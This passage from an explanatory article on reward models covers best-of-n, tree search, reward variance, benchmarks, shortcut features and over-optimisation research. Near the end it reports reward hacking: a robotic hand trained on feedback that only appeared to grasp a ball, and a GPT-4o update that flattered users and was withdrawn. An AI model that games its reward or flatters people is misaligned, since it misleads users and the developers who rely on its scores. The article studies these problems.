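For Qwen3 with n = 16, the system produced 51% more steps per second, and its accuracy fell by about 3% in relative terms. The solutions had more steps, so the overall saving was smaller than the increase in speed. The system accepted 77% to 92% of the small model's steps. Some rejected steps were correct but worded very differently from how the large model would have written them.

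Geuter and colleagues also prove that, with enough samples, selecting drafts by their adjusted scores comes as close as desired to the large model's ideal policy. But at the settings they used, if scores can reach 1, the proof requires more than 10^17 samples to guarantee a divergence of at most one nat. The case for the method therefore depends on the measured results, which come from problems with checkable answers.

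### Making the scorer cheaper

In those experiments, the process reward model had 7 billion parameters, more than either of the small models that wrote the drafts, and it accounted for a significant part of the running time. A conventional scorer processes each candidate from scratch, even though the language model already computed a detailed internal representation of the text while writing it.

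*HSRM* (Li and Zhu, 2026) reuses that representation. Its scorer has about 2 million parameters and reads the language model's internal activations at the end of each reasoning step. Li and Zhu trained it on 64 sampled solutions to each training problem, labelled by whether the final answer was correct. They tested it by using it to select the best of eight solutions, with four sizes of Qwen3 on four sets of mathematics problems. In 15 of the 16 combinations, it matched or beat a 55-million-parameter scorer that reads the text.

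A process reward model with 7 billion parameters still did better than the small scorer on the harder problems, especially those from AIME, an American mathematics competition. The small scorer needs access to the language model's internal representations, so a company that rents a model through a restricted interface can't use it. The results also don't show whether these representations would predict human preferences as well as they predict correctness.

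### When tree search is worth the cost

Tree search works best when the scores are reliable. Wei and colleagues report that MCTS-based methods commonly improve results in mathematics and programming by 10 to 40% over greedy decoding, in which the model always takes the most likely token. In open-ended writing, where no program can check the answer, they find that search usually improves little on a strong method of generating a single answer.

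The figures for mathematics and programming probably overstate the benefit of the tree search itself. Greedy decoding produces one answer, while the search may produce dozens, so best-of-n or a majority vote with the same amount of computation would produce some of the same gain. Wei and colleagues acknowledge that published comparisons often mix the effect of the search with differences in model size and in the computation used for scoring, and propose that researchers separately report the computation used for writing, scoring and checking.

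Errors in the scores do more damage when the search relies on them repeatedly. Suppose a solution has ten steps, and at each one the search chooses between a correct and an incorrect continuation. If the scorer chooses correctly 90% of the time and the search keeps only one continuation, all ten choices will be correct in 35% of cases. With 99% accuracy, the figure rises to 90%. Beam search and MCTS can recover from some mistakes, but not if the scorer keeps making the same one. A longer search then finds more solutions that score highly because of the error. Wei and colleagues cite studies in which accuracy fell as the amount of search increased.

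They say tree search is also a poor choice in two other situations. On easy problems, there is little room for improvement, so the extra computation is mostly wasted. When scoring takes too much computation, the search can't explore many alternatives. As a rough guide, they suggest using 20 to 30% of the computation for scoring. When any of these conditions rules out tree search, they recommend re-ranking a few finished answers or taking a majority vote. The dinner reply has no correct answer to vote on, so the remaining option is re-ranking, as in best-of-n with a small n.

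## Why the best reward model differs between the two uses

Best-of-n only needs the reward model to rank the answers to each prompt correctly. Reinforcement learning also depends on how far apart the scores are, because an answer's advantage is a difference between scores. A reward model that ranks answers very well can therefore work well for best-of-n but be a bad choice for fine-tuning.

### Two reward models with the same ranking

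Suppose two reward models both rank the dinner replies in the order warm, stiff, curt, mistaken, and give their lowest score to a fifth reply, an insult that the policy would write about once in a billion attempts. One model gives clearly different scores to the first four replies, which are the ones the policy actually writes. The other gives those four similar scores and uses most of its range to separate them from the insult.

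| Reply | Probability | Spread-out scores | Bunched scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warm | 30% | 2.0 | 2.000 |
| Stiff | 20% | 1.0 | 1.990 |
| Curt | 40% | 0.5 | 1.985 |
| Mistaken | 10% | −3.0 | 1.950 |
| Insult | almost 0 | −3.5 | −3.500 |

Best-of-4 returns the warm reply 76% of the time with either model, but reinforcement learning learns much more slowly with the bunched scores. If the policy has one parameter per reply, the average gradient for the warm reply's parameter is the reply's probability times its lead over the average score. This is 0.3 × 1.3, or 0.39, with the spread-out scores and 0.3 × 0.013, or 0.0039, with the bunched scores, so training with the bunched scores needs about 100 times as many steps to make the same early progress.

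The KL penalty adds to the problem, because when the scores are bunched, a better reply earns little extra reward to offset it. The original policy gives the warm reply 30% of the time. With β = 1, the ideal policy gives it 65% of the time under the spread-out scores and 30.4% under the bunched ones.

A developer could multiply the bunched scores by 100, and GRPO does something similar when it divides by the standard deviation. Rescaling works well here because the bunched scores of the four common replies are an exact scaled-down copy of the spread-out ones, with no noise to magnify.

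### Why low variance slows training

*What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) measures the spread of scores by their variance under the policy. For each prompt, this is the average squared distance between an answer's score and the policy's mean score. The variance is 1.91 for the spread-out scores and 0.00019 for the bunched ones. The insult hardly affects either figure because the policy almost never writes it. Multiplying every score by 10 multiplies the variance by 100, so researchers put reward models on a common scale before comparing them.

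Their main theorem sets a minimum on how long policy-gradient training takes to raise the average score by a given amount:

time ≥ constant × variance^(−1/3)

The variance here is the average over the training prompts at the start of training. The bunched scores have 10,000 times less variance than the spread-out ones, so their minimum time is about 22 times as long. The slowdown in the simple example was about 100 times, which is consistent with that minimum. The theorem applies to the true quality of the answers as well as to the reward model's scores, so even a reward model that ranks every answer correctly can make training extremely slow.

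The proof relies on the softmax, the function a language model uses to convert its raw number for each token into a probability. Under the softmax, an answer contributes little to the gradient if it is improbable or if its score is close to the average. When variance is low, nearly every answer meets one of these conditions, so the gradient is tiny. Razin and colleagues also show that the gradient changes slowly, so it can't grow quickly once training begins, and the parameters stay near their starting point for a long time.

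Accuracy, the share of answer pairs that a reward model orders correctly, doesn't prevent this. Razin and colleagues prove that a reward model with almost no accuracy can train a policy faster than a perfectly accurate one. Suppose a reward model gives the warm reply 2.0 points but orders the others backwards, with 0.1 for the mistaken reply, 0 for the curt one and −0.1 for the stiff one. It gets three of the six pairs right. With n possible answers, such a model gets n − 1 of the n(n − 1)/2 pairs right, a share of 2/n, which is close to zero for a language model because n is so large.

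The backwards model would still push the warm reply up by 0.42, slightly more than the accurate, spread-out model does. But best-of-4 using the backwards model would return the mistaken reply whenever the samples included it but no warm one, which happens 11% of the time. With a correct ranking, best-of-4 would return the mistaken reply only if all four samples were mistaken, which happens 0.01% of the time. Razin and colleagues also show that a perfectly accurate reward model is always optimal for best-of-n.

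Reward variance depends on the policy as well as the reward model. A reward model that gives a high score to one excellent answer and the same low score to everything else can train a policy that sometimes produces that answer, but a policy that almost never produces it will get nearly constant scores and learn very slowly. The best reward model can therefore differ between policies, even when the prompts and the true quality of the answers are the same.

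The results on inaccurate reward models and on different policies assume a tabular policy, which has a separate adjustable number for every possible answer to every prompt. In a real language model, answers share parameters, so making one more likely also changes others. The result on minimum training time does apply to ordinary language models, but all the theorems assume exact gradients and vanishingly small steps, whereas real training estimates gradients from samples. High variance also doesn't guarantee fast progress, since the theorem shows only that low variance prevents it.

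The contrast is sharpest for plain best-of-n. Soft best-of-n and tree searches that average scores depend on the gaps too.

### Testing variance and accuracy on real models

To test the theory, Razin and colleagues trained Pythia-2.8B, a small open language model, with RLOO. They used the scores of ArmoRM, a public reward model, as the true scores, in place of human judgement. They then trained five reward models on ArmoRM's preferences between pairs of answers, varying how many pairs came from Pythia's own answers and how many from UltraFeedback, a public dataset of other models' answers. They made a sixth by shrinking the differences between the true scores without changing their order.

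| Reward model | Variance | Accuracy on the policy's own answers | Accuracy on other models' answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% own answers | 0.630 | 66.0% | 63.0% |
| 75% own answers | 0.616 | 65.6% | 73.2% |
| 50% own answers | 0.555 | 64.0% | 75.8% |
| 25% own answers | 0.438 | 61.6% | 75.4% |
| 0% own answers | 0.314 | 58.7% | 76.2% |
| True scores | 0.256 | 100% | 100% |
| True scores, squeezed | 0.111 | 100% | 100% |

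Training on the squeezed scores raised true quality much more slowly than training on the less accurate reward models. For the first couple of passes through the prompts, training on a learned reward model even worked better than training on the true scores. With longer training, quality under the learned models levelled off sooner and sometimes fell.

After one pass, the gain in true quality had a correlation of 0.83 with variance and −0.28 with accuracy on the policy's own answers. The negative correlation does not show that accuracy is harmful, because it comes from only a few reward models, including one that the researchers built to be accurate and slow. An average of variance and accuracy predicted the gain best, with a correlation of 0.94.

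Models trained with accurate reward models usually reached a given level of true quality with less movement away from the reference model, measured in nats. A developer may therefore have to choose between a high-variance reward model, which saves training computation, and a more accurate one, which keeps the trained model closer to the reference model for the same quality.

The experiment also shows that testing a reward model on other models' answers can be misleading. The reward model trained entirely on UltraFeedback answers ranked 76.2% of such pairs correctly, the best result among the learned models, but only 58.7% of pairs that the policy wrote. Reward models with this pattern worked poorly for fine-tuning. Best-of-n has the same problem because it also applies the reward model to the policy's own answers. However, its candidates come from a fixed policy, while reinforcement learning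 keeps changing the answers that the reward model scores.

In another experiment, Razin and colleagues used four public reward models of up to 8 billion parameters to train several Pythia and Llama policies of up to about 3 billion. The reward model that produced the highest true quality differed from policy to policy. RM-Gemma-2B had the highest variance for every policy and produced the largest rise in its own scores, but it was inaccurate, so true quality didn't rise correspondingly.

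### What a benchmark score predicts

Developers often choose a reward model by its score on a benchmark. *RewardBench 2* contains 1,865 prompts in six domains: factual accuracy, precise instructions, mathematics, safety, staying on topic, and questions with several right answers. Most of the prompts are real users' questions that no earlier benchmark had included. In the first five domains, each prompt comes with one right answer and three wrong ones, and the reward model must give the right one the highest score. Guessing would succeed 25% of the time, compared with 50% on benchmarks that use pairs.

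The 8-billion-parameter Skywork-Reward-V2 model led the original results with 84.1, ahead of the rubric-based judge LMUnit at 82.1. The same Skywork score was still the second highest in the comparison in *Skill-RM* (2026). The hardest domain was precise instructions, such as answering without the letter u, where the Skywork model scored 66.3.

For best-of-n, a reward model's score on the *RewardBench 2* benchmark is a good guide to how well it chooses answers. *RewardBench 2* tested 113 reward models by having each choose among 16 answers to every prompt from seven other test sets. Tulu 3 8B SFT, an open language model, wrote the answers. The correlation between a reward model's benchmark score and the average quality of its choices was 0.87. The paper deliberately used a fairly weak language model, because stronger ones got so many answers right that the choice of reward model mattered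 less.

The benchmark is a much weaker guide to results from reinforcement learning. The team used 17 reward models to fine-tune the same Tulu model with PPO, then tested the resulting models on nine sets of tasks. The original model averaged 54.1 on these tasks. Because the best-of-16 and PPO averages come from different sets of tasks, only figures in the same column of the table are comparable.

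| Reward models | Number | *RewardBench 2* score | Best-of-16 average | PPO average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same lineage as the policy, matching prompts | 9 | 49.8–68.7 | 48.0–53.8 | 59.5–60.7 |
| Same lineage, deliberately poor | 3 | 6.1–42.0 | 20.8–49.8 | 38.0–56.4 |
| Different lineage | 3 | 69.4–72.9 | 54.7–56.4 | 54.5–56.4 |
| Same lineage, different prompts | 2 | 65.6–66.7 | 49.2–50.0 | 57.0–58.5 |

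The three reward models from a different lineage had the highest benchmark scores and made the best choices in best-of-16, but they added at most 2.3 points in PPO. The nine with the same lineage and matching prompts added 5.4 to 6.6 points. One of the deliberately poor reward models, with a benchmark score of 42.0, did as well in PPO as the best of those three.

Training the reward model on different prompts from those used in PPO also hurt PPO results. The two reward models trained this way did worse at selection than most of the nine with matching prompts, so the figures don't support *RewardBench 2*'s description of them as good at it.

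The three reward models of "different lineage" start from Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, which shares a pretrained network with Tulu 3 8B but had different later training. The team repeated the PPO runs with a weaker KL penalty and found the same gap, so the size of the penalty doesn't seem to explain it.

Its cause is less certain. In a separate test with answers from eight language models, reward models tended to rank answers from their own base model, or from its close relatives, higher than other reward models did. In best-of-16, a Llama-based reward model can only choose among Tulu's answers, so a bias toward Llama's style has limited effect. In PPO, the same bias could train the policy away from what it does well. Low variance in the scores for Tulu's answers could also be responsible, but *RewardBench 2* doesn't test either explanation. Its evidence for the problem comes from only three reward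 models, all built on the same network, so it also can't show how common the problem is.

Among the nine reward models with matching lineage and prompts, benchmark scores varied by almost 19 points, while PPO results varied by no more than 1.2. A benchmark can therefore help developers avoid a very bad reward model for PPO, but not choose the best of several decent ones. The team recommends training a network from the policy's own lineage with the data and settings of a high-scoring reward model, instead of using the finished reward model.

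### Length, flattery and formatting

A wide spread of scores helps only if it reflects quality. Some of the spread can come from shortcuts, which are features such as length, flattery and formatting that often accompany good answers in the training data without making an answer good. In an example from *RM-Bench* (Liu, Yao and colleagues, 2024), a reward model scored three explanations of Schrödinger's cat. The correct one got 4.48 points. Changing "superposition" to "entanglement" made it wrong but lowered its score only to 4.47. A longer version of the wrong explanation got 4.66.

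Best-of-n would return the long wrong answer if it were among the candidates. If only the two short answers were candidates, best-of-n would choose the correct one because it scores 0.01 points higher, but so small a difference would provide almost no training signal for reinforcement learning. If a policy sampled all three answers, RLOO would give the long wrong answer an advantage of about +0.19, the correct answer about −0.09 and the short wrong answer about −0.10, so training would make the correct answer less likely.

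Liu, Yao and colleagues built a benchmark to measure this weakness. GPT-4o wrote right and wrong answers to the same prompts, each in three styles: short, detailed, and detailed with Markdown formatting such as headings and lists. In the hardest comparisons, the wrong answer has the more elaborate style. In 2024, a leading 8-billion-parameter Skywork model scored the right answer higher in 46.6% of these, below the 50% expected from guessing.

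Newer reward models score far higher on RM-Bench. *Patterning in Practice* (2026) lists 86.5% for the 8-billion-parameter Skywork-Reward-V2 model and 93.5% for a version trained on 40 million pairs. But RM-Bench varies only length and Markdown, so a model with a high score may still rely on other shortcuts.

### Finding shortcuts with counterfactual tests

A counterfactual test changes one feature of an answer, leaves the rest alone and checks whether the score changes. In *RewardExplainer*, He, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained a language model to read two answers and suggest a behaviour that might explain why one scored higher. Another language model adds the behaviour to the lower-scoring answer and removes it from the higher-scoring one, and the reward model scores both again. The suggestion passes both tests if the lower-scoring answer's score rises and the higher-scoring answer's score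 falls. Even the best version of the explainer passed both less than half the time, so a plausible explanation isn't reliable without this check.

A study by He and colleagues identified six likely shortcuts from 50 pairs scored by the reward model RM-Mistral-7B. It illustrated the shortcuts with a question about a model's expected accuracy, to which the plain answer is "around 70%".

| Shortcut | Change to the plain answer |
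|---|---|
| Padding | Repeats the 70% figure in other words |
| Polished wording | Replaces "expect" with "anticipate" |
| Echoing the user | Restates the earlier accuracy of 68% |
| Broader scope | Mentions other measures the user didn't ask about |
| Firmness | Replaces "can expect" with "should expect" |
| Numerical caveats | Claims 80–90% confidence in the estimate |

The same reward model also gave higher scores to friendly, validating language, which He and colleagues link to flattery. Some of the other features it rewarded were sensible, such as direct answers and ordered steps. Whether a feature is a shortcut or a sign of real quality can depend on the prompt. For example, a numerical caveat is useful when data support it.

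### Correcting the reward model

He and colleagues corrected reward models by adding shortcuts, such as padding, to answers that people had rejected. They left the preferred answer unchanged, checked that it was still better, and trained the reward model on the new pair. If padded answers lose often enough, the model stops giving high scores for padding. They used a benchmark of answers designed to exploit reward models to compare this method with training on the same amount of ordinary preference data.

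| Reward model | Original | Ordinary extra data | Targeted pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| FsfairX-LLaMA3 | 70.2 | 74.8 | 77.8 |
| RM-Mistral-7B | 70.2 | 76.2 | 78.7 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2, 1.7 billion parameters | 76.9 | 77.6 | 78.0 |

Ordinary data accounted for more than half of each improvement, which leaves about 3.1, 2.5 and 0.4 points for the targeted pairs. The Skywork model, which started with the highest score, gained little, and its flattery score fell from 79.5 to 77.1.

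*DynaCF* (Liu, Miao and colleagues, 2026) instead reduces the influence of training pairs that teach shortcuts. It uses fixed rules to make plainer versions of each preferred answer, then measures how much that answer's lead over the rejected answer changes. If the lead falls from 1.0 to 0.4 points, the pair's weight in the Bradley-Terry loss falls from 1 to 0.4. If the preference reverses, the weight falls further, but never below 0.1.

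They repeat these measurements throughout training because a reward model's shortcuts change as it learns. For a 4-billion-parameter model, this raised accuracy on RM-Bench's hardest comparisons from 41.3% to 50.0%. Measuring only once, before training, lowered accuracy from 41.3% to 38.5%. An 8-billion-parameter model's accuracy rose from 49.8% to 54.4%, but its *RewardBench 2* score rose only from 67.9 to 68.0. Both models remained far below the best Skywork results on RM-Bench's hardest comparisons.

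These corrections aim to improve how reward models rank answers, so they should help best-of-n most directly. Their effect on reinforcement learning is harder to predict from benchmark scores. If much of the variance in the scores for a policy's answers came from length or flattery, removing that influence could make the scores more accurate but training slower. To find out, developers would need to measure how much the corrected model's scores vary across their own policy's answers.

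## What happens when the score is pushed too far

Over-optimisation happens when a developer raises the reward model's score so far that the quality it stands for stops rising, or falls. It is a case of Goodhart's law, the adage that a measure stops being a good one once it becomes a target. It can happen in both uses of a reward model, whether the developer raises the score by drawing more samples (best-of-n) or by training for longer (reinforcement learning).

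### When part of the score is noise

Suppose an assistant writes many versions of the dinner reply, and each version's score equals its true quality plus random noise. Quality and noise are independent, and both follow a normal distribution with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 point. The version with the highest score is probably better than average, but noise has probably also raised its score above its true quality.

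Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, work out how much of a high score is real. When quality and noise both average zero,

expected quality = score × Var(quality) / [Var(quality) + Var(noise)].

The two variances are equal here, so half of any score is quality and half is luck.

| n | Expected best score | Expected quality | Expected noise |
|---|---|---|---|
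| 4 | 1.46 | 0.73 | 0.73 |
| 16 | 2.50 | 1.25 | 1.25 |
| 64 | 3.31 | 1.66 | 1.66 |

The score overstates quality by more and more as n grows. But quality still rises, because the formula multiplies the score by a positive constant. More noise of this kind makes the constant smaller but never negative, so it reduces the gain without making quality fall. If the noise had a standard deviation of 2 points, best-of-64 would gain 1.05 points of quality instead of 1.66.

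The proof assumes the noise is normal or stays within very narrow limits. Rare, huge errors behave differently. Suppose the score is accurate except for a fault that adds 100 points to one answer in a thousand, whatever its quality. Best-of-100 usually draws no faulty answers and gains about 2.3 points of quality. Best-of-1,000 draws at least one 63% of the time, so the gain drops to about 1.4 points.

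Quality can also fall because the reward model's errors depend on the answer. Suppose a second thank-you improves the dinner reply but a tenth spoils it. A reward model trained only on replies with at most two will probably keep giving higher scores as thank-yous are added. A learned preference for long answers can fail in the same way. Gao and colleagues expect failures outside the range of the training data to explain most of the decline in their experiments.

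### An experiment with a stand-in for people

Measuring over-optimisation directly would require people to rate a very large number of answers, so Gao and colleagues used a reward model instead. Their "gold" model was the 6-billion-parameter reward model from InstructGPT, and they treated its scores as the truth. It compared 100,000 pairs of answers, and they used 90,000 of these comparisons to train smaller reward models, called proxies, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then used each proxy to optimise the answers of a 1.2-billion-parameter policy, through best-of-n and through reinforcement learning with PPO, and tracked the gold score.

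The proxy score kept climbing, while the gold score rose and then fell. Let d be the square root of the KL divergence from the initial policy. The gain in gold score, R, followed these curves:

- Best-of-n: R = d(α − βd)
- Reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β log d)

In both formulas, α sets how fast the gold score rises and β sets how strongly over-optimisation reduces it. Their values depend on the method and the proxy. The gold score peaks where the slope is zero, at d = α/(2β) for best-of-n and d = e^(α/β − 1) for reinforcement learning.

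With invented values of α = 1 and β = 0.25, the gain from best-of-n peaks at 1.0 when the KL divergence is 4 nats, which takes about 150 samples. It falls to 0.75 at 9 nats, or about 22,000 samples. For reinforcement learning, with invented values of α = 1 and β = 0.5, the gain peaks at 1.36 at 7.4 nats and falls to 0.98 at 25 nats.

The team chose the form of the best-of-n curve using data up to n = 1,000, or about 6 nats. They then ran the experiment up to n = 60,000, or about 10 nats, and the results matched the curve's prediction. The reinforcement-learning curve is less trustworthy near the start, where its slope is infinite.

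The team also published the answers that best-of-n chose for one riddle, "What is full of holes but still holds water?", using a proxy with 12 million parameters.

| n | Subject of the chosen answer | Proxy score | Gold score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | A sponge | 0.23 | 0.48 |
| 100 | A tornado | 0.90 | −0.34 |
| 3,000 | A bore hole | 0.90 | 0.27 |
| 30,000 | A pothole | 0.95 | 0.55 |

Searching ten samples was enough to find the right answer, but a larger search replaced it with "tornado." The gold score varies erratically on a single question, and the curves are smooth only when averaged over many questions. The gold model also scored "pothole" above the correct answer, "sponge," so it is an imperfect judge of riddles.

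Larger proxies held up better under optimization. In reinforcement learning, α hardly changed as the proxy grew, while β fell steadily. Training on more comparisons also helped, but proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 did little better than guessing. Repeating the same 2,000 comparisons four times didn't change the gold score, while using 8,000 different comparisons improved it substantially.

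A larger policy did not exploit the proxy more. In a comparison of policies with 1.2 and 6 billion parameters, the larger one gained less from optimisation because it started out better, but both reached their highest gold score at almost the same KL divergence. Results from only two sizes are weak evidence about much larger policies.

### Reinforcement learning compared with best-of-n

Reinforcement learning needed a far larger KL divergence than best-of-n, both to improve the gold score and to over-optimise. The KL divergence of best-of-n grows only with the logarithm of n. In reinforcement learning, each step starts from the policy that the last step produced, and without a KL penalty the divergence grew roughly with the square of the number of steps.

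Best-of-n therefore gained more quality per nat of KL divergence. But Gao and colleagues argue that KL shouldn't be used to compare the amount of optimisation between methods, because a policy can increase its divergence through changes that affect neither score, such as writing "I would" instead of "I'd".

When the team plotted the gold score against the proxy score instead, the two methods looked much more alike. At first, matching best-of-n's gold score took a larger rise in proxy score with reinforcement learning, but reinforcement learning's gold score peaked higher. Best-of-n still gained more gold score per nat. Both results come mainly from one set of tasks, with mostly default PPO settings.

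The same experiments tested whether the KL penalty in RLHF prevents over-optimisation. A stronger penalty made the policy stop moving away from its starting point sooner, but the gold score at any given KL divergence was the same as without the penalty, so the effect was like ending training early. The penalty raised the proxy score at a given divergence, which widened the gap between the proxy and gold scores. Gao and colleagues warn that this finding may be particularly sensitive to the training settings. If it holds, developers who use the penalty still have to find out where to stop.

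### How far a given number of ratings can go

Gao and colleagues varied the number of comparisons but found no clean rule for its effect. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, propose one. In their model, the true quality of each possible response follows a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, and a developer has M comparisons and a KL budget of K nats. They prove that

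gain in quality ≤ σ × √(2 × min{K, ln(1 + 2pM)}),

where p is the share of all responses that would suit a given prompt. Leaving out the constants, the gain grows with the square root of the smaller of K and log M.

The limit from K is the √(2 × KL) that the ideal policy achieves when scores are normally distributed. The limit from M depends on how many responses the data covers. M comparisons involve at most 2M responses, of which 2pM on average suit the prompt. The data contains no information about the quality of any other response, so a developer can do no better than pick the best of about 2pM candidates. The expected maximum of m normal draws is at most √(2 ln m) standard deviations, which gives the limit from M. Aouad and colleagues also prove that, when K and M are large, a suitable set of comparisons gets within a factor of about √2 of the bound.

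The rule suggests a KL budget of about ln(pM) nats, so ten times as many comparisons would raise the budget by only 2.3 nats. Doubling the attainable gain requires four times the budget, so a developer with a thousand relevant comparisons would need about a trillion.

To test the rule, the team used a 70-billion-parameter reward model as the gold model. They trained proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters on 600 to 300,000 comparisons, then recorded the highest gold score that best-of-n reached with up to 8,192 samples. The table shows how much of the variation in that peak each formula explains for the smallest proxy.

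| Peak gain grows with | Variation explained |
|---|---|
| √(log M) | 99.2% |
| log M | 99.0% |
| √M | 80.3% |
| M | 57.1% |

The results clearly rule out growth as fast as √M. They don't distinguish √(log M) from log M for the smallest proxy, and log M fitted slightly better when the comparisons contained realistic noise. For the two larger proxies, √(log M) fitted slightly better, and the difference was statistically significant. The team added comparisons by adding prompts, so some of the improvement may come from the greater variety of prompts.

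The experiments also didn't test reinforcement learning itself. Aouad and colleagues approximated it by reweighting sampled answers towards the ideal policy, without training a policy. Their bound on how much a developer can gain levels off once K exceeds ln(1 + 2pM), so it doesn't predict how much a developer can lose by going further, as happened when the gold scores fell in Gao and colleagues' experiment.

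### Why a large n can hurt

A reward model can be accurate on average and still be wrong about a few rare answers. Suppose it scores every answer correctly from 0 to 1, except for a worthless answer that the policy writes once in a thousand attempts, which gets the only perfect score. The average squared error is just 0.001. Best-of-10 sampling returns the worthless answer 1% of the time, but best-of-1,000 returns it 63% of the time.

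Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, turn this into a general bound. They compare best-of-n with a good policy that the developer would like to match. For scores between 0 and 1, and leaving out constants and logarithms, best-of-n falls short of that policy's average quality by at most

C/n + √(n × ε²).

Here ε² is the reward model's average squared error on the reference model's answers. C, the coverage coefficient, is large when the good policy relies on answers that the reference model rarely writes. As n grows, the first term shrinks because the samples are more likely to include a good answer, but the second term grows because best-of-n can make an overrated answer up to n times as likely as it is under the reference model.

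A developer who knew the best n could balance the two terms, making the shortfall proportional to ε^(2/3). Huang and colleagues prove that best-of-n can't do better in general, but other methods can achieve a shortfall proportional to ε. If ε = 0.001, the shortfall is 0.01 for best-of-n and 0.001 for these other methods, again leaving out constants.

Their own method, InferenceTimePessimism, reaches the lower figure. It gives each answer the weight

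max{0, (score − λ)/β},

where β is a setting and λ is chosen so that the weights average 1 under the reference model. The software then accepts or rejects samples at random so that the chance of returning an answer is its original probability times its weight. This is the exact solution when the penalty for leaving the reference model is the chi-squared divergence, which punishes large increases in an answer's probability more heavily than KL does.

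Suppose a reward model gives every ordinary answer 0.5 and mistakenly gives 1.0 to an answer with a probability of one in a million. Under the chi-squared method with β = 0.1, λ is 0.4 and the overrated answer becomes 6 times as likely. Under the ideal policy for a KL penalty with the same β, it would become about 148 times as likely. Best-of-n with a million samples would return it 63% of the time. Drawing more samples doesn't weaken the chi-squared method's protection, because its weights depend on β and not on n.

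Huang and colleagues tested both methods on mathematics and science questions with up to 8,192 samples. The table shows the percentage increase in accuracy on GSM8K over the reference model, Phi-3-Mini.

| Reward model | Best-of-8,192 | InferenceTimePessimism |
|---|---|---|
| OASST, 1.4 billion parameters | −5.6 | 0.9 |
| Gemma-RM, 2 billion | 4.1 | 5.6 |
| Llama-RM, 3 billion | 12.1 | 12.0 |
| ArmoRM, 7 billion | 13.1 | 12.4 |

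The new method helped most with the weakest reward model, where best-of-n made the answers worse than a single sample. Best-of-n did not have this problem with the two larger reward models. Many of the differences across the full set of tests were not statistically significant. The comparison also favours the new method, because the team picked the best β for it but fixed n at 8,192 for best-of-n. A smaller n might have removed much of the difference.

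### Why win rate gives a different verdict

Adam Block, who worked on that paper, also co-wrote a later one that defends best-of-n, *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment* (Sriraman and Block, 2026). Sriraman and Block measure success by win rate, the share of comparisons in which the chosen answer is truly better than a fresh answer from the reference model, with ties counting as half. They prove that, by this measure, best-of-n with a well-chosen n is as good as any method that works by sampling and scoring, up to a logarithmic factor.

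Judging by win rate changes the verdict on best-of-n because a win counts the same however large it is. Suppose 999 answers in a thousand have a quality spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the last has a quality of 100. One method always returns an answer of quality 0.99, and another always returns the best answer. The second method's average quality is about 100 times higher, but the win rates are 98.9% and 99.95%. The earlier proof that best-of-n falls short relied on rare answers of this kind, whose true quality is far from what the reward model predicts. Mistakes about them can dominate an average but barely affect a win rate.

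The two papers also measure a reward model's accuracy differently. Huang and colleagues assume a small squared error, which depends on the size of the scores. Sriraman and Block assume that the reward model rarely misranks two typical answers. Doubling every score would leave best-of-n's choices and the ranking error unchanged, but it could greatly increase the squared error. Neither kind of accuracy guarantees the other, so the theorems don't contradict each other.

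Sriraman and Block consider win rate the more natural measure because people usually supply choices between answers, and a Bradley-Terry score is only inferred from those choices. That argument is good for chat and creative writing but weaker where one bad answer can do serious harm, because win rate counts a dangerous mistake and a clumsy sentence as one loss each. Even by win rate, best-of-n over-optimises when n is too large. The paper proves theorems but reports no experiments, so its results don't establish the right n for a real reward model.

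### Ensembles, softer selection and fresh ratings

An ensemble is a group of reward models whose scores the developer combines, for instance by taking the average or the lowest. In the noise example, averaging four models with independent errors would cut the noise variance to a quarter, and best-of-64 would gain 2.10 points of quality instead of 1.66. But models trained on the same ratings tend to share errors, and averaging can't remove a fault they all have, such as favoring longer answers. Eisenstein and others, cited by Aouad and colleagues, state in their paper's title that ensembles "mitigate but do not eliminate reward hacking". An ensemble of four also takes four times as much computation to score answers, and planning repeats that scoring for every prompt.

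Softer selection methods don't always return the highest-scoring answer. Soft best-of-n chooses at random, weighted by score, and InferenceTimePessimism uses its capped weights. Sriraman and Block propose the simpler rule of choosing at random from a fixed top share of the samples. With 1,000 samples and a share of one in 20, the software picks one of the 50 highest-scoring answers. No answer can become much more than 20 times as likely as it was before selection, however many samples the developer draws, and they prove that extra samples don't cause over-optimisation.

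The drawback is that most of those samples add little. By the reward model's scores, the rule's answer beats a fresh one about 97.5% of the time, and best-of-20 already does so about 95% of the time. Sriraman and Block expect developers to keep using best-of-n unless they need a guarantee that a larger search will do no harm. Developers also still have to choose the share for this rule, just as they have to choose n for best-of-n.

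Retraining the reward model on fresh ratings of the policy's latest answers addresses the cause more directly. Gao and colleagues estimate the benefit from their reinforcement-learning curve. If k equal rounds cover a total distance d, and each round follows the same curve from its own starting point, the final gold score is higher by

β × d × log k.

With the invented values α = 1 and β = 0.5, covering a distance of d = 4 gains 1.23 points in one round and 2.61 in two. This estimate assumes that α and β stay the same in every round and that distances add up. It can't hold for arbitrarily many rounds, because the total gain would then grow without limit. Fresh ratings also leave α unchanged, so they don't recover what the search loses to ordinary noise.

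Of these remedies, collecting new ratings takes the most human work. Reinforcement learning needs new ratings more than best-of-n does, because its policy keeps changing. With best-of-n, a developer could have people rate the high-scoring answers that the search returns, and keep using those ratings for as long as the policy is in service.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

Gao and colleagues' experiment leaves out errors in the ratings themselves. People sometimes prefer an answer that only looks good. Gao and colleagues mention a robotic hand, trained on human feedback, that learned to appear to grasp a ball without grasping it. More ratings of the same kind would not fix this, because they would contain the same mistake and the reward model would learn it.

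Something similar seems to have happened in ChatGPT. On 25 April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model behind it. Users complained that the new version flattered them, and the company withdrew the update within days. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT-4o*.

OpenAI's *Expanding on sycophancy*, a longer account published soon afterwards, describes several changes intended to make better use of user feedback, memory and fresher data. One added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI considered this signal often useful, since a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. But the changes "weakened the influence of our primary reward signal", according to a passage quoted in Futurism's *Flattening Flattery*. The company had also concluded that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback", as quoted in *Sycophancy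 in GPT-4o* (2025).

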